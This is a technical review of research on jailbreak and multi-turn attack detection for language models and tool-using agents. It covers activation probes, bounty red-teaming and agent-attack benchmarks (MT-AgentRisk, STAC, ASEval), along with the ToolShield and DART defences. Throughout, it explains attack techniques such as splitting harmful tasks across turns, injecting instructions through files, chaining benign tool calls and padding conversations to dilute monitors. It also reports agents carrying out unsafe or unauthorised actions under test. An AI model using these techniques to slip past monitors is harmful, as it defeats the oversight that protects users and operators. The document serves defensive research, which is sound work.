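Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe must score the exchange after every token. A harmful exchange often starts with harmless text. With ordinary training, the probe would tend to score that text as partly harmful, because the same opening appears under both labels.

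The probe gives each token a raw score, the logit z_t, which is positive when the probe favours the label "harmful". During training, Cunningham and colleagues first average the logits over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd token does not make the text look harmful. In use, the monitor applies a running average instead, because this requires storing only one number.

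They then weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe judges the text to be at that point:

L = Σ w_t × loss_t, where w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_j exp(z̄_j)

Here z̄_t is the averaged logit, and loss_t is the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from the label. Suppose the averaged logits at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −3 and 3. The third point gets 99.7% of the weight, and the total loss is 0.06. With equal weights the loss would be 2.37, and training would push up the scores of the harmless opening. For a harmless exchange with the same three scores, the weighted loss would be 3.04, against 1.04 with equal weights. Training therefore penalises the probe very little for low scores on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

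The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by human red teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. An attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the classifier never flagged it. The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, almost as low as that of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model. Removing the averaging, the weighting or some of the layers made the probe worse. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

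The probe and the Haiku classifier also tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their logits worked much better than either alone. Combining two language-model classifiers helped less, probably because their errors were more alike. The researchers chose the best weights on the test data, which slightly favours the combinations, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The attacks were all fixed in advance, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

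### What the probe costs

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, the protected model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so the probe needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe is so cheap because the protected model has already computed the activations.

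Nearly all the remaining cost comes from the second stage. In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25. The classifier can therefore overrule a moderately suspicious probe.

### Real traffic and paid attackers

Anthropic offered red teamers up to $35,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many harmful questions. The red teamers had eight target questions, and an answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from an undefended model. The table shows the number of attacks that succeeded on more than five questions. Costs are scaled so that the previous system's cost is 100.

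| System | Cost | Successful attacks found | Red-team queries | Successful attacks per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then Haiku 4.5 classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

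The reduction in cost is the clearest result. The system with the probe costs about one fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, the system normally scores real traffic without blocking anything. The rate includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate can't be higher than 0.05%, but that could still mean up to 5,000 wrongly refused exchanges in every 10 million. Cunningham and colleagues compare the rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its first system in 2025. The drop within their own study was smaller, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two systems in between refused less.

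The red-teaming result is encouraging but uncertain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But if the final system were no safer than the original pair of classifiers, about 3.7 high-risk attacks would be expected in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of one or none. The difference could therefore be due to chance, and the evidence that the probe improved on the exchange classifier is even weaker. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems, replacing four of the questions and giving attackers practice questions with grading criteria.

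Results from a bounty programme also depend on who takes part. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the system with two language-model classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also found that software bugs could let attacks through, however good the classifier was. Tests of a whole service can reveal such bugs, unlike tests of a probe on saved activations.

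Participants could change their approach after a refusal, which makes this a stronger test than replaying saved attacks. But Cunningham and colleagues do not report separate results for multi-turn attacks, so it isn't clear how well the system would resist Crescendo.

### Gemini probes on unfamiliar inputs

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides more information about conversations. The researchers trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to monitor because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes read users' messages but not the model's replies.

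The training data consisted mainly of short prompts and included only 41 multi-turn attacks. In the tests, some prompts placed a harmful request before, between or after large collections of computer code. Similar harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks in the tests were synthetic conversations that began innocently and became openly malicious. The researchers also applied published jailbreak methods, such as adding a GCG suffix, to harmful prompts, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories.

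Each design in the table combines token scores differently. Attention weighting is a version of the learned weighting that Kantamneni and colleagues used. The window design applies attention weighting to every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the text. The first two numeric columns give false-positive rates, and the others give the share of attacks missed.

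| Classifier | Long, harmless | Multi-turn, harmless | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest running average | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention weighting | 0.0% | 3.3% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Same, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
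| Highest ten-token window | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging scores across all tokens misses almost every attack in a long prompt because harmless tokens dilute the score. Attention weighting does nearly as badly when the probe is trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts solves this problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The window design gets a similar result from short training prompts because it uses the score of the worst ten-token window, which harmless text elsewhere can't dilute.

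The window probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. The highest running average missed only about one in twenty, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security, which would make it unusable for many legitimate customers. The training data had only 41 multi-turn examples, so adding more might help. The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with 259 attacks and 61 harmless conversations, so the difference between 4.9% and 11.5% in the harmless column is only four conversations.

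These attacks may be easier to detect than Crescendo because their last messages openly state a malicious aim. A monitor that reads only the latest input could also miss a harmful reply from the model. If the attack continues, the reply becomes part of the next input, but by then the user has already received it.

The choice of threshold also affects every figure in the table. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. When they raised the weight to fifty times, the window probe's false-positive rate on short, ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the share of multi-turn attacks it missed rose from 26.3% to 39.4%.

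### Attackers who try again

Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten requests adaptive red teaming, but the attacker made only one attempt at each request. An attempt succeeded if it got past the monitor and the reply was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. Because of the second condition, the attacker could not succeed by making the request harmless.

In earlier experiments, the attacker had up to ten attempts and learned after each one whether it had fooled the monitor and the model. It did no better than if it had repeated its first attempt independently. With a 20% chance of success each time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts may therefore help this kind of automated attacker more than feedback does, though a skilled person might make better use of the feedback. An automated search for better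 attack instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system uses the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Flash. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, the second classifier also reviews the exchanges that the probe scores as most harmful. The combination had a slightly lower overall error than Flash alone, though the error bars overlap, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives both 8% and about 3% as the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting.

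Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini products. They do not name the deployed design or give its refusal rate on real traffic, so the table describes candidates for deployment, which may not include the monitor customers use. None of the designs in their main comparison uses SAE features.

### Activation monitors in the models of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, two of the three models in that family. The classifiers cover sensitive subjects and can intervene while the model is writing. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, adds that the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. This resembles TrajGuard, which also uses an activation score that takes little compute to decide when to run a slower judge.

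OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This figure does not separate the effect of the activation classifiers from that of the other safeguards. Some of the additional blocks are probably mistakes, since OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users and lets them retry with a less capable model. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 with multi-turn jailbreaks that adapt and escalate during the conversation, but without the full set of production safeguards. The results therefore can't show whether the activation classifiers would have stopped those attacks.

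OpenAI built on the same safeguards for the more capable GPT-6 Astra and improved their use of context from several conversations (*Path to Astra*, 2026). This could matter for multi-turn attacks because an attacker can also spread a task over separate chats. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI attributes this improvement to training the model, so it is not evidence that the monitors work.

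Anthropic now uses its staged design against cyberattacks too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a language-model classifier, which takes the probe's result into account. Anthropic added attacks from automated red teamers to the training data and gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The training data therefore includes the kind of activity that the Gemini study left out, but this does not show how many attacks on agents the monitor catches.

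OpenAI runs a separate monitor for agents whenever customers use Astra with tools, and this takes significant computing power. The monitor is mainly meant to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions, whether or not a user has tried to jailbreak it. OpenAI describes it as a set of classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions, which suggests that they read text instead of activations.

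## Multi-turn attacks on tool-using agents: what the benchmarks show

A language model with tools, or tool-using agent, can do harm without writing anything harmful, for instance by deleting a file. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test attacks on agents, and in all three the agents did worse when the attacker spread the task over several turns.

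### What changes when a model has tools

In a chat, a filter can delete a harmful reply before the user reads it, but an agent does harm through its actions, which may be impossible to undo. An agent may also refuse a request in its reply and still make the forbidden tool call, as Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*. A monitor that reads only replies would wrongly record this as a refusal.

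Tools give attackers another way to influence an agent. The result of each tool call enters the model's context alongside the user's messages, so text in a web page or file can affect what the agent does next.

Finally, a series of tool calls can cause harm even when each call is permitted. Suppose an office agent may copy files between folders and change who has access to them. A user asks it to copy the staff records into an empty folder, and two messages later asks it to give everyone access to that folder. Each call is routine, but together they expose the records. A check on the second call can't detect this unless it also accounts for what the first call put in the folder.

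### Three cases that need different defences

The same leak could happen in three ways. The user may have planned it and split the request over several messages to hide the aim. Or the user may be honest, and the instruction to open the folder may come from a document the agent reads, which is an indirect prompt injection. Or there may be no attacker, and the agent may give everyone access because a colleague can't open a file.

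Research on agent safety often treats these cases together, although some work separates them. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by whether they come from the agent's own flaws, an outside attacker or the agent's interactions. *ToolSafe* (2026) proposes a check on individual tool calls. Its labelling instructions include one question about whether an action is harmful and another about whether a third party diverted the agent from the user's request.

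A defence against prompt injection may do nothing against a malicious user. Some such defences keep the user's trusted instructions apart from untrusted tool results. Li, He and colleagues (2025) note in *STAC* that this doesn't target a malicious user, who writes in the trusted channel.

If the user is malicious, the harmfulness signal that an activation monitor reads might grow over the user's messages, as Husieva and Alvarez found in chats. With an injection, the user's messages are innocent, so the monitor has to read the tool results. When nobody intends harm, there may be no harmful request, so the monitor would have to detect that the action itself is dangerous.

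There is less evidence about the third case. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), which tested agents with simulated users, reports that most models posed fewer safety risks with benign users than with malicious ones. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a workshop paper, proposes that an agent's own actions can move its surroundings into a risky state, which makes further risky actions more likely. If so, harm could build up over a long run even if every user message is innocent.

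### MT-AgentRisk: the same task in one turn and in several

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark built from 365 harmful tasks that a user could state in a single message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each task as a conversation of two to seven turns with the same goal. About 70% of the rewrites hid the harmful part behind an extra layer, such as a harmless-looking name, and the rest divided the task into smaller steps. The agents could use a browser, a terminal, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and the note-taking service Notion.

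GPT-4.1 classified each trajectory by whether the agent had completed the task, refused it or failed for some other reason. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks completed. Human reviewers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts they checked, but they checked only trajectories that GPT-4.1 had marked as completed, so they couldn't have found successful attacks that it had missed.

Across six models, the attack success rate was 16 percentage points higher on average in the multi-turn version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, from about 45% to 72%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest, at 8.8 points, but its rate also had the least room to rise, since it already completed about 80% of the single-turn tasks. Even GPT-5.2, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, completed 51% of the tasks.

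Splitting up the harmful aim probably explains only part of the effect, because extra length alone also seems to make the agent more vulnerable. Li, Yu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 70 tasks and lengthened the conversations in two ways. Inserting simple, unrelated tasks between the original turns raised the ASR, though by less than dividing the task into more steps. An attacker could use the same padding against a monitor that averages its scores over the conversation. Some of the Gemini probes missed attacks in long prompts because of such averaging.

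### ToolShield: safety guidance learned in advance

Li, Yu and colleagues also proposed a defence, ToolShield, which prepares an agent for a new tool before any user interacts with it. The agent reads the tool's documentation and considers how each function could cause harm, alone or together with other tools. It writes test tasks for the risky functions and carries them out in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. It then turns the result of each test into a short piece of guidance, which it adds to a list, uses to improve an existing entry, or discards as a repeat.

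During real use, the finished list is in the agent's context. The list for all five tools takes up about 2,500 to 6,400 tokens, depending on the model that wrote it. ToolShield doesn't retrain the model or read its activations, so it also works with closed models.

On MT-AgentRisk, ToolShield lowered the attack success rate by 30 points on average. The reduction ranged from 18.6 points for the model it helped least to 49.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate fell from 72% to 22%. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a later rerun on six models, in which ToolShield lowered the rate by a similar amount, from 84% to 55%. With DART, the paper's own activation-based defence, the rate was 25%.

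ToolShield caused no refusals on 170 general harmless tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the share of tasks completed fell only from 95.3% to 94.1%. This is a fairly easy test of over-refusal, because an agent is more likely to make mistakes on harmless conversations that resemble the attacks, such as a genuine request to clear out old files. Li, Yu and colleagues also asked a language model to write harmless tasks that the guidance might wrongly block, and found no false alarms on those.

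The comparison of ToolShield with other defences used 100 of the multi-turn tasks, again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cost given for each defence is what it added while the agent ran.

| Defence | ASR | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | – |
| Language model that checks the trajectory at each step | 16% | $1.22 |
| ToolShield | 15% | $0.66 |
| Both | 7% | $1.86 |

LlamaFirewall, an existing set of filters for prompts and code, lowered the attack success rate by only about 3 points. The effectiveness of a text-based defence clearly depends on whether it considers the trajectory or looks for openly harmful content.

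The 100 tasks seem unusually difficult for the undefended agent, though they were supposedly a random sample. Its ASR was 88% on them and 72% on the full benchmark, a gap that random sampling would rarely produce. With ToolShield, the ASR was lower on the sample than on the full benchmark (15% against 22%), so the table probably exaggerates ToolShield's benefit.

### STAC: every step but the last is harmless

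The attacks in MT-AgentRisk follow a fixed script, and some of their steps look suspicious on their own. STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) is harder to defend against in both respects. Li, He and colleagues first published it in September 2025 and later added a test of ToolShield. Each attack is a chain of two to six tool calls, of which only the last is harmful. The researchers ran every chain in its environment to make sure the calls worked.

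The 483 attacks take place in simulated environments. Four complex environments from SHADE-Arena cover banking, travel, office work and updating a spam filter. Another 62 simpler environments come from Agent-SafetyBench. The attacker knows the tools and data in the environment but can't see the model's weights or system prompt.

The agent under test receives an invented conversation in which it has already made the early calls. A live attacker, played by GPT-4.1, then has up to three turns to obtain the harmful call. The paper labels these turns T, T+1 and T+2. The defences are in the system prompt from the beginning, so T+2 is the attacker's third attempt, not two turns after a defence was switched on.

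GPT-4.1 both plans the attacks and judges the results. After each attempt, it reads the tool history and scores progress towards the goal from −3 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a success. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to check its scores.

Without a defence, the average attack success rate over eight agents was 80.0% on the first attempt and 91.2% by the third. On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single message with the same goal. Some of that difference may come from the additional attempts. Even with no preparation, as in the single-message test, these agents often carried out the harmful last step.

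These rates are for an unusually well-informed attacker. In a smaller test with a real file system and browser, the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. The attack success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5% with chains prepared in advance and 12.5% without them.

Li, He and colleagues tested five defences. Spotlighting marks the user's text with a special character so that the agent can distinguish it from system instructions. The failure-modes prompt lists ten kinds of mistake to avoid. The summary prompt instructs the agent to summarise what the user has been trying to achieve over the whole conversation, and the reasoning prompt instructs it to weigh harms against benefits before each tool call. For ToolShield, they gave the agent guidance drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments, which should have made the defence more effective. The table gives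 the attack success rate (ASR).

| Defence | GPT-4.1, first attempt | GPT-4.1, by third | Qwen3-32B, by third | Mistral-Small, by third | Llama-3.3-70B, by third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 91.3% | 94.0% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 92.5% | 81.2% | 83.0% | 91.9% |
| Failure modes | 85.1% | 93.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 92.5% |
| Summary | 79.3% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 74.3% | 86.7% |
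| Reasoning | 58.6% | 86.7% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 78.1% | – | – | – |

On the three additional agents, the four prompts left the attack success rate between 74.3% and 92.5%. The reasoning prompt seemed to help GPT-4.1 after one attempt, but two more attempts removed most of the benefit. A test that stops at the first refusal would have greatly overestimated that benefit. ToolShield held up better, though it still let through more than three-quarters of the attacks.

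Small differences in the table may mean little, since each figure comes from a single run. On Qwen3-32B, all four prompts scored within two points of one another, though spotlighting hardly helped GPT-4.1. The judge also rated 4–6% of the attacker's final messages in those Qwen runs as openly harmful, compared with none in the run without a defence. Some of the apparent protection on Qwen may therefore come from clumsier attacks.

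Li, He and colleagues then showed the attacker the exact text of each prompt defence and told it to get around that defence. By the third attempt, its success rate against GPT-4.1 was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than before. An attacker can always ignore what it knows, so the drop reflects this attacker's poor use of the information more than the strength of the defences. The attacker stopped relying on the natural flow of the conversation and tried to argue its way past the prompt, for example with hypothetical framings, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse.

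None of the five defences read or changed the model's activations. Li, He and colleagues mention O'Brien and colleagues' clamping study among the defences developed for chatbots, and say the effect of such defences on agents is largely unexplored.

### ASEval: risk cases built from harmless conversations

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to generate tests that cover all three of the cases above to some extent. Language models first write harmless conversations, each with a working set of files and a task that requires tools. Another model then introduces a risk by changing the user's messages, the tool results or both. The agent sees an altered tool result only if it makes the matching call, so it can still choose how to carry out the task.

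This process produced 742 harmless conversations and 1,512 risk cases. About half of the risk cases use familiar techniques from attacks on chatbots. The others exploit features particular to agents by spreading an aim over several turns, placing instructions in files that the agent trusts, or hiding a dangerous step in a reasonable workflow. A few need no malicious content, such as a vague request to tidy up that leads the agent to delete things it should have kept. These cases resemble accidents, although someone chose the wording to cause harm.

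Ma and colleagues ran the cases on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works directly on a user's computer, with eleven different models. They ran each case three times because agents behave differently from one run to the next, and each run used a fresh container with real tools. They then used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge from the whole trajectory whether the agent had actually carried out the risky action. Its judgement differed from a person's in seven of the 200 trajectories that both had labelled.

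The agents carried out the risky action at least once in 22.9% of cases on average with the familiar techniques, and in 47.4% with the agent-specific ones. The agent-specific rate ranged from 15.2% for GPT-5.4 to 77.7% for Qwen3.5-35B. On average, the agents carried out the action in all three runs in 21.8% of the agent-specific cases.

Attacks spread over several turns succeeded in 51.3% of cases, compared with 40.9% for a single altered user message and 13.6% for a single altered tool result. The three kinds of attack also differ in technique, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. OpenClaw's built-in protection for tool results may partly explain the low figure for altered tool results.

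Each risk case has a harmless original with the same files and a similar task, which makes the design suitable for testing monitors. A monitor that reacts only to passwords or system administration should flag both versions. Ma and colleagues used the originals to check that the agents could still do their jobs, and most models completed more than 90% of them. In a preliminary test of defences, existing guardrail models and newer versions of OpenClaw reduced the risks only to a limited extent.

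### Monitors that read the trajectory as text

An activation monitor for agents has to compete with text-based defences that take the whole trajectory into account, such as ToolShield and the step-by-step language-model check. *ToolSafe* examines each proposed tool call and can block it before it runs. MAGE keeps a separate memory of safety-relevant events and judges each pending action against it. *Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression for Long-Horizon Agent Safety* (2026) condenses a long trajectory so that a detector can combine scattered evidence. Its method, also called TRACE, is unrelated to Miah and colleagues' defence of the same name.

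Li, He and colleagues report that MAGE greatly reduced the success of STAC attacks in its developers' tests, but those tests replayed saved attacks. Nobody has shown that MAGE would stop an attacker who changes the plan after a refusal. Dai and colleagues ran MAGE and ToolShield on three small open models to compare them with their own method, which works inside the model. The best rival defence left the attack success rate at roughly 20% to 34%.

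Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, try to give a warning before anything harmful happens. Like Hu and colleagues' barrier-function filter, their monitor, RECAST, works from embeddings of the text, but it includes the model's replies as well as the user's messages. It looks at how recent exchanges relate to older ones. After turn t, it estimates

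π_t(h) = P(the first unsafe turn is t + h)

for each of the next few turns. If π_t(1) = 0.2 and π_t(2) = 0.3, there is a 50% chance of trouble within two turns, and the operator could intervene now.

RECAST predicted 88.3% of safety failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. That rate is much too high for blocking conversations, though it might be acceptable in the first stage of a multi-stage system. Lin and colleagues trained RECAST partly on harmless discussions of sensitive subjects, which makes the test more realistic. However, it covers only conversations between a user and a model, with no tool calls, so its results may not apply to agents.

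Some tests of trajectory monitors can't show whether a monitor would give a warning in time to prevent harm. *ATBench* (2026), for example, tests whether a monitor can label a completed trajectory as safe or unsafe, but doesn't mark the step where the harm occurs. A monitor could therefore score perfectly even if it only recognised the harm after the agent had caused it.

Text-based monitors can also be slow. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* recreated a method that simulates an agent's possible next actions and has a judge score them. This added about 6.7 seconds to each monitored step, while the agent's whole step took 3.9 seconds. An activation monitor avoids most of that delay.

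## Activation monitors and steering tested on tool-using agents

Most of the monitors described so far score a prompt, a reply or a single token. DART, a defence for agents, measures how far the model's activation has moved since the run began. The October 2026 preprint *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* reports that DART flagged most multi-turn attacks in two benchmarks, but that the agents often ignored the written warning that followed. There is less evidence about other activation-based defences for agents. Researchers have also steered tool calls directly, but to make agents more reliable, not to stop attacks.

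### Adding up an agent's movements

DART divides a run into segments. A segment is a new user message, tool result or other piece of context, together with whatever the agent wrote just before it arrived. DART reads the last token's activation at one layer before and after each segment, and subtracts:

δ_i = h_{i+1} − h_i

It then measures this movement along a safety direction u and adds the scores:

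r_i = δ_i · u, and A_t = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_t

To find u, the method first subtracts the average movement in harmless runs from the average movement in harmful ones. When A_t passes a threshold, DART adds a reminder to the context before the agent's next action. The reminder contains the highest-scoring segment, a warning that the conversation is heading towards an unsafe outcome, and an instruction to refuse. If the segment came from a document or a tool, the instruction can instead be to treat its content as untrusted data.

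Suppose the threshold is 5 and four segments score 1, 2, −1 and 4. The running total reaches 6 at the fourth segment, so DART flags the run and quotes that segment. A monitor that compared each score separately with the same threshold would not have flagged the run.

The intermediate activations cancel when the movements are added, which leaves

A_t = (h_{t+1} − h_0) · u

where h_0 is the activation after the system prompt. The total is therefore a linear probe's score for the current activation, minus a constant. DART has no separate memory of earlier turns, and a later segment can cancel an earlier one, as the third segment partly did in the example. The main benefit of the sum is that it splits the score between segments, so DART can name the step that contributed most.

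DART's developers ran the agent's model over the context a second time to get the activations, which added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per monitored step. Software that saved the activations from the agent's own run would need only the final multiplication, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds. The developers suggest using DART to decide when to run a slower check, such as the simulation of future actions in *Speculative Safety Honeypot*.

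### Why harmless steps should score zero

A direction that separates single segments well can fail when the scores are added up. Suppose movements have two entries, averaging (2, 0) for harmless segments and (1, 2) for harmful ones. The plain direction is the harmful average minus the harmless one, (−1, 2). Along it, an average harmful segment scores 3 and an average harmless one scores −2. After ten harmless segments the total is −20, and a harmful segment raises it only to −17.

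Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a harmless run and a run with a harmful segment can have the same highest total. In a harmless run, the totals are −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the highest is −2. If the fourth segment is harmful, the totals begin −2, −4, −6, −3, and the highest is still −2.

DART's denoising step removes the part of the direction that lies along the harmless average. In the example, this changes (−1, 2) to (0, 2), which gives harmless segments a score of 0 and harmful ones a score of 4. The total now stays at 0 until the harmful segment arrives, however many harmless segments come first. DART also scales the direction to length 1, which doesn't affect the comparison.

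Harmless segments still vary around their average. Suppose activations had a third entry that rose by 3 with each tool result and fell by 3 with each user message. These changes could cancel on average, but one message followed by five tool results would raise the entry by 12. If the safety direction gave any weight to this entry, an ordinary task with many tool calls could trigger a false alarm. DART therefore also finds the directions in which harmless movements vary most and removes them from the safety direction.

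Both removals mattered for Qwen3-8B on ASEval, the benchmark Ma and colleagues built by adding risks to harmless runs. Removing the average alone raised the share of attacks caught from 33% to 45%, but raised the false-positive rate from 0% to 20%. Removing one direction of variation as well let DART catch 72% with no false positives. The final version, which removes the average and fifteen such directions, caught 78%.

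The harmless average mostly reflected how late in the run a segment arrived. The main directions of variation separated tool results from user messages, and one tool from another. DART's developers found that segment length explained little of this variation, so the monitor was probably not just detecting long messages.

### What DART caught

The tests used six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and benchmark, DART fitted the direction on 30 harmful and 30 harmless runs, set the threshold to flag 10% of the harmless runs in a separate calibration set, and was tested on 40 new harmful and 40 new harmless runs.

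| Model | MT-AgentRisk: false positives | ASEval: attacks caught, plain direction | ASEval: attacks caught, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 33% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 7% | 75% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 28% | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% | 12% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 10% | 78% |

On MT-AgentRisk, where the user spreads a harmful task over several messages, DART flagged every attack on all six models. The false-positive rate averaged 12%, close to the intended 10%, but it varied widely between models. An operator would need more than a few dozen harmless runs to set the threshold reliably.

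ASEval was harder because only 1.8 of the 6.7 segments in an average harmful run contained the added risk. DART didn't flag any harmless ASEval runs, but there were only 40 per model, so the true false-positive rate could be several per cent. In 13% to 16% of the harmful runs it flagged, detection was partly luck, because the total passed the threshold on harmless content before the first risky segment arrived.

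The perfect detection on MT-AgentRisk also calls for caution, because even the plain direction separated harmful from harmless runs almost perfectly there, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every model. The attacks may leave a strong trace, or the two sets of conversations may differ in some other way that is easy to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the attack conversations, and DART learned its direction from 30 of them. The test runs were new, but they may have shared a style with the training runs.

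With the reminder, DART lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on MT-AgentRisk from 84% to 25%, while ToolShield lowered it to 55%. The share of harmless runs that didn't end in a refusal fell from 93% to 85% with DART and to 91% with ToolShield. DART had a lower ASR than ToolShield on all six models, but it had learned from attacks in the same benchmark, while ToolShield's guidance comes from the agent's own tests of its tools. On ASEval, DART lowered the average ASR from 97% to 52% without any extra refusals in harmless runs.

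### What these success rates count

In these two tests, an attack counts as successful if the agent's final reply doesn't refuse. The attack success rate therefore doesn't measure whether the agent did any harm. An agent that deleted files and then refused to continue would count as safe, while one that tried to delete them and failed would count as jailbroken.

The measure is particularly awkward for ASEval. An agent that ignores an instruction planted in a file and finishes the user's honest task has behaved well, but the attack counts as successful because the final reply isn't a refusal. This may partly explain why the attack success rate was 97% without a defence. Ma and colleagues judged the agent's actions instead, and found risky ones in fewer than half of their cases on average, though they used a different agent and mostly different models.

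Counting refusals may also favour DART over ToolShield. DART's reminder tells the agent to say that it can't help, whereas general safety guidance might lead an agent to skip the harmful step and continue with the rest of the task. The gap between 25% and 55% shows that DART produced more refusals, but measuring how much more harm it prevented would require checking the tool calls.

### Missed attacks and ignored reminders

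DART can fail by missing an attack or by flagging one and then failing to stop it. On MT-AgentRisk, it missed no attacks, so every attack that still succeeded did so after a reminder. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B refused every time, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B failed to refuse in about half of the attacks.

On ASEval, DART missed about 25% of the attacks on average. If the agents refused these as rarely as they did without a defence, missed attacks account for about 24 of the remaining 52 percentage points, and attacks that DART flagged but the reminder didn't stop account for the other 28. DART's developers attribute the remaining failures to the reminder, but missed attacks seem to matter almost as much on ASEval.

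A reminder can even make an attack more likely to succeed. When the developers also tested DART on single planted instructions from the InjecAgent benchmark, the reminder raised the ASR for instructions to steal data from 33% to 87% on Qwen3-8B and from 7% to 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. The samples were small, but a plausible explanation is that the reminder quotes the planted instruction, and a weaker model may treat the quotation as a new order.

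They then compared the reminder with two alternatives: replacing the suspicious tool result with a note that it had been withheld, and forcing the agent to refuse. The next table covers AgentDojo runs that DART had flagged, in which the agent worked with a messaging service. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task. This ASR can't be just the share of runs without a refusal, as it was in the main tests, because it is low even without intervention.

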